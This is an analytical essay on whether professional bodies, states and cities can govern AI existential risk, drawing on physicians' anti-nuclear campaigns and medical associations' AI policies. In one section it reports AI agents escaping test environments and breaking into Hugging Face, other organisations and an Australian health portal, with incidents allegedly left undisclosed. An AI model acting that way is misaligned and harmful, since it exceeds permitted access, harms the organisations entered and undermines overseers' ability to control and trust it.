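# Whether professional bodies and other institutions below national government can govern AI risk when governments do not act

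## The claim and the institutions it relies on

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and informal norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most proposals rely on national governments or agreements between them. A smaller group relies on institutions below national government to deal with the gravest risks from AI if national governments are unwilling or unable to do so. These institutions are professional bodies (such as medical and engineering associations), industry bodies, states and cities.

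The risks discussed here are existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lower-level institution is any body below national government that sets rules or norms. To reduce these risks, it would chiefly have to influence frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. This approach has precedents outside AI. Geneticists paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s, and physicians organised across the Cold War divide against nuclear weapons in the 1980s. People disagree about how far these precedents apply to AI.

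### The argument

As a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk that is grave and urgent.
2. National governments, and the international bodies they form, will not or cannot reduce that risk in time.
3. Lower-level institutions have some power to reduce it.
4. Anyone with some power to reduce a grave and urgent risk ought to use it when nobody better placed will.
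5. Therefore lower-level institutions must act.

The premise about duty often goes unstated, but most people accept it in ordinary cases. If the lifeguard has left the beach, a passer-by who can swim should go in after a drowning child. The lifeguard's absence means that she is permitted to go in, and perhaps obliged to, but not that she swims well enough to bring the child back. A weak swimmer may do more good by running for help.

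The argument about AI has the same gap between "may act" and "can succeed". Few people would deny a medical association the right to pass a resolution on AI, but whether the resolution changes anything a developer builds is a separate, factual question. The phrase "some power" matters here because it covers even the power to publish a statement. That is enough to support the conclusion that lower-level institutions should do something, though this conclusion commits them to little. The conclusion that they can govern AI risk in place of governments requires them to have enough power over enough developers, which has to be shown case by case.

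Failed attempts to govern AI risk can also do harm. A weak code of conduct can reassure the public and give legislators a reason to wait. A rule that binds only careful companies can shift business to their less careful competitors. The duty to act therefore depends partly on how likely the action is to succeed, and someone who accepts every premise above might still conclude that the best use of a professional body's influence is to press the government to govern AI risk itself.

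### Why the risk has become a live concern

In July 2026 two frontier developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The first public notice came from a victim, the company Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had left an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion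 to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of them, the earliest from April, a Claude model gained access to the real systems of one of three outside organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. When the evidence pointed to a real target, an older model carried on, while the newest stopped. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and warned against drawing much from three uncontrolled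 cases.

OpenAI went further in its fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calling the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It added that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities.

None of this came near an existential catastrophe. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and a sceptic can fairly read the episode as bad security practice. The incidents are better evidence for a narrower claim, that developers do not always know what their agents are doing and that outsiders learn of it mostly when a company chooses to tell them. A lawsuit brought by a state has since put disputed numbers on the second point. On 16 November California's attorney general,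 Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents, of which it had made 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that no court has tested the allegations and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, OpenAI had not made about two thirds of the incidents public. Any institution that hopes to govern this conduct, at whatever level, would first need a way to find out about it.

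### Whether governments will act

The premise about government failure contains two assertions, that governments will not act and that they cannot. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, gave three causes for the reluctance in an essay for *Just Security*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. First, power over the technology has moved from public to private hands. Academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI index. Second, most states fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. Third, international arrangements for problems that need joint action work badly, as climate change has shown.

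Chesterman also drew on a dilemma that David Collingridge had described half a century earlier. A young technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. On this account, a government that holds back may be acting rationally, especially a small one, which has to follow rules made by larger powers. This counts against the claim about lower-level institutions, because if small countries have little say over the rules, most cities and professional associations have even less. Chesterman's summary was that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Lower-level institutions mostly have the interest but lack the leverage, although a state where frontier developers have their headquarters might be an exception.

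Chesterman's remedy was an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for commitments not to build weapons. He saw two large obstacles. International organisations are poorly suited to giving companies a seat, and AI had produced no shock comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were recent memories when the nuclear agency's founders negotiated. Industry bodies do not face the first obstacle, since companies are their members, but they do face the problem Chesterman saw in industry standards generally, which is that companies have every incentive to release stronger models with few safeguards.

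Some prominent figures dispute the claim that governments *cannot* act. On 27 March 2026, The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other senior public figures, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the former presidents Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos. They rejected three excuses for inaction: that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They argued that governments have the power to act and a duty to protect their citizens by doing so.

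The Elders' declaration establishes less than its signatories' standing might suggest. It is a call to act and contains little on how rival governments would reach agreement. Its concerns range from weapons and surveillance to data centres' water use, so extinction is not its main subject. It also does not weaken the prediction that governments *will not* act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that US states are legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. The Elders do provide a reason to suspect the argument for governing AI below the national level when it comes from people who would rather governments stayed out.

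Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, holds almost the opposite view. In *How Power Works*, an essay he wrote within days of OpenAI's July disclosure, he argues that neither government regulation nor self-regulation by companies will work. The first country or company to build AI of roughly human ability stands to gain so much, he reasons, that neither countries nor companies will hold back. He adds that anyone can download and alter an openly released model, and that developers do not fully understand what they build. Nuclear arms control worked, he says, because only governments had the weapons, but he thinks AI is more like biological weapons, which are easy to hide and which, in his view, treaties have failed to restrain.

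Ross's most general argument rests on the concept of a complex system, one with very many independent parts that keep adapting to each other. Small causes can have large and unpredictable effects in such a system, so he concludes that no central authority can steer it. He proposes instead to "immunise" society by spreading knowledge, values and defensive technology so widely that people can resist harm wherever it starts. He calls this only a hypothesis and says he is not an expert in AI.

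Ross's argument gives no support to people who cite the failure of governments and companies as a reason to turn to professional bodies. He says that control is impossible for distributed institutions as well as for central ones, so by his reasoning a licensing board or a state regulator fails just as a ministry does. His reasoning is also too sweeping. Financial markets and infectious diseases have many adapting parts, and rules about bank capital or vaccination change outcomes there without controlling everything. Ross denies that finance is complex in his sense, and cites the crash of 2008 as proof that its regulators failed anyway. His scepticism is more convincing against rules that depend on finding every copy of a model than against rules for the few companies training the largest ones.

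Adam Thierer favours professional bodies more than the other writers do, and has the least sympathy for the alarm that usually accompanies the claim. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, he called a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argued that bans and pauses are futile because countries will not give up capabilities that their adversaries are pursuing. He preferred continuous communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, and "soft law", meaning informal norms and agreements that no court enforces. He thought soft law could be the only option even where a stricter approach might be justified.

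Thierer starts from the view that people should be free to develop AI without prior permission. He warned that heavy controls might create new dangers by blocking useful technologies or setting nations against each other. He therefore values professional norms as one tool among several, whether or not governments act. This role is more modest than the one the argument gives them, and soft law is more likely to fill it. It would satisfy few people who think the risk of extinction is high, since developers can by definition ignore soft law.

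### Subsidiarity, and how far it stretches

Supporters of action below national government can appeal to subsidiarity, the established political principle that a task belongs to the lowest level able to do it well, with higher levels helping where lower ones cannot. Its classic statement comes from Catholic social teaching. In *Quadragesimo Anno*, a papal letter on the social order, Pius XI (1931) called it an injustice to assign to "a greater and higher association what lesser and subordinate organizations can do".

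Pius XI was concerned that individualism had destroyed the associations that once stood between citizens and the state, leaving the state overwhelmed by all the burdens they had carried. He thought that if the state let smaller groups handle "matters and concerns of lesser importance", it would be freer to do what only it could do: "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He also conceded that changed conditions had left small associations unable to do many tasks.

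The European Union made the idea a legal test in Article 5 of its founding treaty (*Title I Common Provisions*). Outside the areas reserved to it, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim at national, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* describes the rule as both protecting the states' freedom to decide and authorising the Union to step in when they fall short.

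In both texts, the lower level tries first and the higher level helps if it fails. The claim about AI reverses this order, with the higher level failing to act and the task falling to the levels below. Neither text contains a rule for that case. Applied directly, both would assign existential risk from AI to the highest level, since a model trained in one city can affect people anywhere and human survival is not a concern of lesser importance. Pius XI also expressly reserved the task of restraining for the state, and restraint is most of what governing AI risk would involve.

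Subsidiarity can still support something smaller. Some parts of the problem are local, such as how a hospital uses an AI system or what a profession tells its members about the work they should refuse, and for those parts the principle applies in the ordinary way. For the rest, supporters need the argument from emergency, and an emergency does not enlarge anyone's powers. Article 5 pairs subsidiarity with a rule of conferral, under which the Union has only the competences that its member states have given it. Professional bodies are in a similar position. They have the powers that a legislature or their own members have given them, and a government's inaction adds none. (Whether a government that considers regulation and refuses it has failed at all is a further dispute.)

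### What a professional body can do

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made the best-known case for giving occupational groups a public role, chiefly in the preface he added in 1902 to *The Division of Labour in Society*. He thought modern economic life suffered from anomie, a lack of shared rules that people feel bound by. He argued that the state could not supply these rules because its officials were too far from any given trade to know its problems, and its laws were too general to fit them. Individuals could not supply them either, because people do not feel bound by rules they make only for themselves. An occupational group could turn expectations into obligations because its members know the work and see each other often enough for approval and disgrace to matter. In his lectures on professional ethics, Durkheim also argued that occupational groups and the state each protect the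 individual from being dominated by the other.

Pius XI reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He wrote that people in the same occupation form associations as naturally as neighbours form towns, and that these guilds should put the common good of the country first. That last condition is difficult to meet because guilds had a long record of protecting their members' incomes, and staff at a frontier developer may share its financial interest in moving fast.

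Durkheim's point about knowledge applies well to AI, because legislators depend on the people they would regulate to explain the technology. But he also believed that the old guilds died out because they stayed within the town while trade outgrew it, and that an occupational group has to extend as far as its market does. The market for AI is worldwide, so by his reasoning a national association of AI engineers would be too small.

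A professional body is an association that sets standards for an occupation and, in some cases, controls who may practise it. These bodies vary widely in power, mainly depending on whether their authority comes from statute or from their members' consent.

Control of entry is the strongest power a professional body can have. Licensing laws let only approved people do certain work, so anyone who loses approval loses the right to do that work. An association cannot create such a law by itself. In American medicine, state law requires the licence and state boards issue it, while membership of the American Medical Association is voluntary. A weaker form of control protects only a title. British law reserves the title "architect" for people on a register, but anyone may design a building. Without a statute, a body can still examine and certify people, but employers can ignore the certificate.

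A professional body can also shape training by accrediting university courses and running its own. For this it needs only universities and students who value its approval. Accreditation has more force when a licensing law requires an accredited degree. Without such a law, it influences what newcomers learn but does not affect existing practitioners.

Members of a professional body can adopt a code of conduct without legislation, and the code binds them as a condition of membership. Courts sometimes treat a code as evidence of what a competent practitioner would have done, which can extend its influence to people who never signed it. The lack of a statute weakens discipline most. An association can investigate, reprimand and expel a member. Its finding may end the member's career if the occupation is licensed and the licensing authority acts on it, but in an unlicensed occupation an expelled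 member can keep working. A voluntary body also cannot force an employer to hand over documents, which matters in AI because the companies hold most of the evidence.

Technical standards reach beyond the members of the body that writes them. A committee of engineers can write a specification that manufacturers, insurers and buyers adopt because it is useful, and lawmakers can make it compulsory. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a voluntary code for steam boilers in the 1910s, after a series of deadly explosions, and US states later wrote it into law.

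Public advocacy, finally, requires only members who are willing to let the body speak for them. It relies on the trust people place in doctors or engineers, and it is usually aimed at the government. A body that relies on advocacy alone is therefore trying to get the government to act rather than acting in its place.

Professional bodies are poorly placed to govern AI. Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train an AI model, so computing associations have only the powers that rest on consent. Competition law also limits what competitors may jointly agree to refuse. Professional codes apply to individuals, but companies decide whether to train or release a frontier model. If an engineer refuses the work on grounds of conscience, the company can usually replace her unless many of her colleagues also refuse.

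### Three tests

Whether a body is entitled to act and whether it can succeed are separate questions. The first concerns legitimacy, which is a body's right to make rules for others. Legitimacy is judged by the body's mandate (who gave it authority), its accountability (who can remove its leaders) and its treatment of those affected (whether they had a hearing). A state legislature answers only to its own voters, but its rules may change products that people use everywhere. A professional association answers to members whom the public did not choose. How much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it is doing. It needs very little to publish a warning and a great deal to close a laboratory.

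Coordination means getting every actor whose conduct matters to follow compatible rules, including those that gain by staying out. Partial coverage still reduces many harms. A river is cleaner if nine in ten factories stop polluting it. Existential risk may be different, because a single developer outside the rules could be enough to cause the catastrophe, and its competitors' restraint makes staying outside more profitable. But there are few frontier developers, and a rule that covered all of them might delay the danger even if others caught up later.

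A rule is effective if it changes conduct and lowers the risk, not merely if it has been announced or adopted. Conduct can change without lowering the risk. For example, a company might file every report that a code requires and still build exactly the model it had planned. Nobody can count the existential catastrophes that did not happen, so the usable evidence is what developers built, delayed or abandoned, and whether they would have done so anyway. Where conduct did change, it is also necessary to establish why. Members sometimes comply because they accept the rule, and sometimes because of a public backstop, a public authority that can compel compliance if the lower-level institution fails. Pius XI wanted the professions to govern themselves, but even he expected public authority to be ready to defend the order they belonged to.

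## Physicians: from nuclear war to AI

Doctors can reduce the risks from nuclear weapons and AI only by persuading other people, using their knowledge and the public's trust. They do not build either technology, and a medical licence gives them no power over the people who do. Geneticists, by contrast, could stop their own experiments when they worried about them. Doctors began campaigning against nuclear war in 1961, and since 2023 a few have used that campaign as a model for their work on AI.

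### The medical case against nuclear war

The cardiologist Bernard Lown and other Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961. The following May, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their study of what a nuclear attack would do to Massachusetts. They took the attack from a scenario in congressional hearings, estimated the deaths and injuries, and asked how much help doctors could give. Most of Boston's doctors would be dead or injured. Each doctor still able to work would face well over a thousand badly injured people, with few hospitals, drugs or blood supplies left.

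These estimates contradicted the official civil defence message that a prepared population could survive a nuclear war. Whether a burned patient survives without fluids and surgery is a medical question, and the doctors could answer it from ordinary practice and the records of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, without needing an opinion about Soviet intentions or military strategy.

The organisation dwindled after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician working in Boston, led its revival at the end of the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s it had tens of thousands of members. Its doctors held public meetings to describe what a bomb would do to the audience's own city. They could cite *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), in which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated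 that the whole country could treat one or two thousand cases of severe burns, while a single weapon might cause more than ten thousand.

Doctors did once find a form of cooperation they could withhold from the government. In 1980 the US Defense Department began asking civilian hospitals to set aside beds for soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. Physicians for Social Responsibility opposed the plan because it made nuclear war look manageable, and some hospitals refused to join. The refusals brought the campaign publicity but did not affect any weapons, and the government later made the plan part of a general disaster system.

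### Working with Soviet doctors

Critics could object that a purely American campaign weakened only one side. In December 1980 Lown and two American colleagues met three Soviet doctors in Geneva, and together they founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of national groups. Lown's main partner was Evgeny Chazov, a cardiologist he already knew through research on sudden cardiac death. Chazov was also the personal physician of Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and soon joined the Communist Party's Central Committee.

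The federation addressed only nuclear war and stayed out of other disputes between the two blocs. This made Soviet participation possible and gave the doctors an audience that no Western peace group could reach. In June 1982 Soviet state television broadcast a discussion in which American and Soviet doctors explained how little medicine could do after a nuclear war. By 1985 the federation had more than 100,000 members in about forty countries. That year it won the Nobel Peace Prize for spreading authoritative information about the consequences of nuclear war.

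Several Western European politicians objected to the prize because Chazov had signed a letter in 1973 denouncing Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who later won the same prize. Their concern about the federation's legitimacy had some merit, since Western members could attack their own governments' weapons in public, while Soviet members could say only what their government allowed. Lown accepted that imbalance in exchange for contact with people the Soviet leadership listened to.

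### What historians credit to the doctors

Governments had other reasons to do nearly everything the doctors asked for. The 1963 treaty on atmospheric tests followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders, and each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. Public alarm about fallout did matter, but much of the evidence behind it came from outside Physicians for Social Responsibility. In St Louis, scientists and local residents collected children's milk teeth and measured their levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the tests produced and that the body deposits in bone.

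The 1980s provide a better test, because the doctors then had direct access to a head of government. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and Lown urged him in person that December to extend the pause. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credits doctors and scientists working across the East-West divide with a real part in Gorbachev's decisions on testing. He argues that power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that outsiders struggled to reach anyone, but persuading one leader could change policy. In American politics, outsiders could reach many people, but many people could also block a change. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

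Lawrence Wittner (2003), in *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, argues that public pressure from the anti-nuclear movement as a whole pushed even hostile governments towards disarmament. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, emphasise Soviet economic decline, which made the arms race unaffordable. Ronald Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 also helped. We cannot test what would have happened without the physicians. Most plausibly, they made nuclear war harder to present as survivable and gave Gorbachev respectable support for the eighteen-month moratorium on nuclear testing, which he had other reasons to adopt.

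The federation's later record is similar. In 2007 it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which helped bring about the 2017 treaty banning them. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The World Health Organization before the Court

In the early 1990s the federation helped run a campaign for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Some UN bodies can request these non-binding statements of the law, so the campaigners turned to the World Health Organization, the UN's health agency. Its experts had concluded in the 1980s that no health service could cope with a nuclear war and that prevention was the only remedy.

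In May 1993 the World Health Organization's member states voted 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice about the use of nuclear weapons. They asked whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution. On 8 July 1996 the Court declined, by 11 votes to 3, to answer.

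A specialised agency may request an opinion if the General Assembly has authorised it to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court accepted that the first two conditions were met but held that the question fell outside the agency's activities. It distinguished the effects of nuclear weapons from their legality. The agency's constitution lets it study what the weapons do to health, prepare for their use and help the victims, and that work is the same whether or not an attack was lawful.

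The Court based this on the principle of speciality, which holds that states create an international organisation for particular purposes and that it has only the powers that serve them. An organisation may have unwritten powers, but only where its tasks require them, and the Court saw no such need here. It added that under the UN Charter, the United Nations itself deals with the use of force and disarmament, while the specialised agencies deal with their own fields. War affects health, food, labour and culture, so this division would mean little if every agency could address the law of war because war affects its field. The Court also found no earlier practice to support the request, and said that one resolution, which many members had opposed, could not create a practice by itself.

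Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenting judges, thought this too narrow. Ordinary medical reasoning supports him, because an agency that cannot treat a harm has to prevent it, and the law is one means of prevention. Under the majority's answer, the agency may say that nuclear war would overwhelm every hospital on earth, but it cannot obtain a ruling on whether starting one would be legal.

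The doctors' argument reached the Court instead through the General Assembly, whose mandate covers almost everything. The Assembly had sent a similar question, which the Court answered on the same day. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

The principle of speciality limits organisations that states create by treaty to the functions those states gave them. It does not bind a private medical association, which may pass a resolution on anything its members like. But the association still faces a similar limit, because people who trust doctors about the effects of a technology may see no reason to trust them about who should be allowed to build it.

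### AI as a threat to health

Two leaders of the doctors' federation, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, co-wrote an early medical warning about AI with three colleagues. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), published in *BMJ Global Health*, described three ways in which the misuse of existing kinds of AI could damage health: the control and manipulation of people, autonomous weapons, and the loss of work. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) compared the threat described in the article to that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

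According to *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, the authors' examples of manipulation included the use of AI to subvert elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and for surveillance in China and at least 75 other countries. They warned that cheap armed drones able to choose their own targets could kill "at an industrial scale". They also cited estimates that AI would eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade, and pointed to the well-established link between unemployment and ill health.

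Besides these three threats, the paper described an existential one from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn to perform the full range of human tasks, and in particular from a version able to improve itself. The paper argued that such a machine might harm or subjugate people, deliberately or not, once it was connected to the internet, vehicles and weapons. It called for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI until effective regulation was in place, and GRC World Forums, a publisher for risk and compliance staff, quoted that passage. The press release described this as a moratorium on "AI research", which would also have stopped work on AI that reads X-rays.

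Medical expertise supports some of the article's claims better than others. Doctors have decades of research on how losing a job affects health, but nothing comparable on self-improving machines, where the article relies on other people's forecasts. A moratorium would also need inspectors who could tell whether a company's system was improving itself, which is a task for computer scientists with access to the company.

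Some medical ethicists would rather address existing harms. A post on one of BMJ's blogs lists child sexual abuse and labour exploitation among them, and says the remedy is to work with the communities that suffer them rather than look to the distant future. This is a reasonable warning about priorities but a weaker reason for silence, since a profession that already issues guidance on subjects from vaccines to war can comment on both present and future harms.

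### Do doctors have credibility on AI?

Richard Armitage is a general practitioner with an honorary post at the University of Nottingham. In *Artificial general intelligence* (2025), written for the online magazine BJGP Life, he argued that AGI poses enormous threats to public health and that doctors therefore have "substantial credibility" in warning about it. Four months later, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025), he developed the case by dividing the threats into misuse and misalignment. Misuse includes attacks on hospital computers, false health information, and help with making biological or other weapons. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals at odds with human values. His example is a machine that, told to improve maternal health, sterilises women by force so that none of them can become pregnant.

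Armitage proposed a coalition of health professionals modelled on International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. It would document AI's effects on health as rigorously as those physicians documented the effects of nuclear weapons, and would explain the technical literature on AI safety in terms that politicians and the public understand. He thinks doctors would bring public trust, experience in explaining risk, practice in weighing innovation against safety, and international professional networks.

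The doctors who warned about nuclear war were not physicists or generals, so critics need a stronger objection than that doctors are not computer scientists. The earlier doctors relied on others for information about the weapons and attack plans, and contributed an analysis of the consequences. In the 1960s and 1980s everybody agreed that the bombs existed and would work, and the argument was about whether a country could survive them, a question on which doctors had evidence. With AI, people already accept that extinction would be bad for health, but they disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control at all, how likely that is and how soon it might happen. Medical training doesn't help answer those questions.

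Medical knowledge is more useful against some of the misuses on Armitage's list. If AI helps someone design a pathogen, the damage will depend on how fast it spreads, how quickly laboratories recognise it and how many intensive care beds are free. Public health doctors already work on those questions. Hospitals are also well placed to judge how long they can function without computers.

AI developers could also borrow practices from medicine. Drug companies test a product in stages before selling it, and doctors report suspected side effects to a regulator that can withdraw the product. But drug trials are binding because a national agency can refuse approval, so making similar trials binding for AI would require government action.

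Doctors also have more to lose this time, because AI, unlike nuclear warheads, can benefit patients. Many doctors already use it and want better versions. That may make their warnings about it more believable, since they clearly don't oppose the technology itself. But a broad halt would deprive their own patients of some of those benefits, and a profession divided over that loss will find it harder to agree on a public position.

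### A specialty for preventing extinction

Devin Kellis goes further and proposes making the prevention of extinction a medical specialty. *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?* (Kellis, 2025), published in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, begins with an imaginary paediatrician whose patients are distressed about climate change. She wonders whether to leave medicine to work on threats to humanity as a whole. Kellis wants her to be able to do that work as a doctor.

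He mainly argues that medicine should prevent what it cannot cure, including extinction, which would also harm every patient at once and prevent future patients from existing. He adds that medicine may itself be raising the risk, through its use of scarce minerals and the 4.4% of greenhouse gas emissions that one report attributes to health care. Yet "no profession has adopted a duty to prevent human extinction". He attributes this to a difference in moral outlook, since medicine stresses duties to one's own patients, while scholars of existential risk tend to add up everyone's interests impartially.

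The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, says in its statement on nuclear weapons that it has a duty to work for their elimination. The federation imposed this duty on itself. The duty covers only one cause of extinction and does not make individual doctors answerable. A doctor's duty to a patient can be enforced because the patient can complain and a licensing board can act. Humanity as a whole cannot lodge a complaint, so a duty to prevent its extinction would depend on conscience.

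Kellis lists skills that would carry over, including knowledge of disease, a grounding in basic science, communication and teamwork. His specialists would judge how credible particular threats were, help colleagues with patients in despair about the future, and draw on emergency, disaster and reproductive medicine to reduce suffering and prolong survival if a catastrophe began. Most would practise the field as a second specialty, as many doctors do with disaster medicine. He suggests starting with an interest group and teaching materials, then a society, a code of ethics, a fellowship and a journal. Volunteers could do all of this, and some of it would be useful. For example, a doctor who understood both epidemics and AI could tell a government which safeguards against engineered pathogens to fund first.

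The weakness is in Kellis's comparison with surgery. He finds it unacceptable that a surgeon trains for nearly a decade while people trying to protect humanity from extinction need no training. But medical training relies on feedback, and surgeons improve because they see which patients live. Extinction offers no opportunity to learn from failure, a point Kellis himself quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kellis's specialists could learn from smaller disasters and near misses, but examiners would have trouble telling whether they were competent or only confident.

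AI is also a minor part of the proposal. Kellis mentions it as one of several technologies that might produce deadlier weapons, but most of his examples concern climate, asteroids and the long-term fate of the sun. A specialist who wanted to assess a frontier model would have to learn the subject from computer scientists, and a certificate in extinction medicine would not give her access to a developer's offices.

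### What medical associations have resolved

During the nuclear campaign, established associations eventually joined the activists. The British Medical Association's 1983 report *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War* concluded that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties of a single one-megaton bomb. The largest associations took no similar step on AI in the resolutions they published in 2025 and 2026, which concern AI in health care.

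The most authoritative document is the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, which delegates adopted in Porto in October 2025. Its central rule is that a licensed physician must review an AI system's output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. In it, the association also addresses consent, data, liability and training, and asks that doctors be free to report incidents. The statement's declared scope is AI in medicine, and it contains nothing on AGI or extinction. The association accepted a duty to work against nuclear weapons, but its main AI policy contains no comparable position on advanced AI.

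National policy follows the same pattern. In June 2026 delegates of the American Medical Association voted for new rules on software that advises doctors and on insurers' use of AI to refuse payment. According to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, it will press for regular audits of insurers' tools, with extra audits when a model or its training data changes significantly. In Britain, the Birmingham division of the British Medical Association proposed a motion in 2025 supporting the responsible use of AI in the health service.

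The associations have good reasons to concentrate on clinics. Doctors have authority there, because a hospital cannot easily run a system that its medical staff refuse to use, and they can see the system's mistakes. They also have an interest in protecting their own work. In May 2026 the World Medical Association and its sister bodies, which together speak for 47 million health workers, told the World Health Assembly that AI must support the relationship between patients and professionals, not replace it (World Health Professions Alliance, *WHA79 Individual Statement*, 2026). That may well be right for patients, but any occupation would say the same about a machine that might take its work.

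Doctors who want to address the larger risk have therefore organised separately. In September 2026, Armitage and two others launched Physicians for AI Safety with a one-sentence statement for doctors to sign, which ranks preventing "severe harm from AI" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023, but replaces "extinction" with "severe harm". This makes it easier for cautious doctors to sign, but less informative about what the signatories fear. Ira Helfand, a former leader of both nuclear organisations, has signed.

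Armitage's letter to potential signatories, reproduced on a local politics blog in Deaton's *Physicians For AI Safety* (2026), cites a recent incident as a reason for urgency. According to the letter, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got past the access controls of a government health data portal and taken non-public files, and that OpenAI had noticed only weeks later. Deaton writes that six prominent physician organisations joined the statement. The letter does not mention them, and Deaton may have confused the statement with the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), a statement on AI in health care that six American associations issued on 1 October.

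In October 2026 a commission appointed by *The Lancet* attempted the kind of measurement that Armitage asked for, assessing 17 threats to human health up to 2100. It judged that only nuclear war and malicious or uncontrolled AI could cause extinction, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet”*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The commission estimated that preventing malicious AI would save 10.4 billion years of healthy life, while obesity could take away 23.1 billion by the end of the century. It stressed how uncertain the AI figure was. The commission presumably gave extinction a low probability, since its figure for AI is lower than its figure for obesity, and its count leaves out everyone who would have been born after 2100. The commission has the prestige of a leading journal, but no association's members voted for its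 findings.

None of this has visibly changed what frontier developers build. Companies continued to train more capable models after the 2023 call for a moratorium, and no government imposed one. The associations' policies may change how hospitals and insurers use AI, which matters to patients but has little effect on existential risk. Physicians for AI Safety is too new to judge by results, though so far it has asked doctors only for a signature. Incidents like the one in Australia suggest a more demanding task that would suit doctors better. Hospitals and health agencies could record and publicly report every intrusion by an AI agent into their systems, so that the public would not have to wait for the developer to notice.

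## Geneticists at Asilomar and the city of Cambridge

In July 1974, eleven biologists in the United States asked colleagues worldwide to join them in postponing certain genetic experiments. Their pause became the standard example of a profession acting on a danger before its government did.

### The letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could cut DNA with enzymes, join a fragment to a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry) and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the fragment as it multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

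Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous into *E. coli*. Microbiologists urged him to drop the idea, and in early 1972 he did. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, attributes the early lack of concern to the training of many people in the new field, who were biochemists and had never had to protect themselves from infection.

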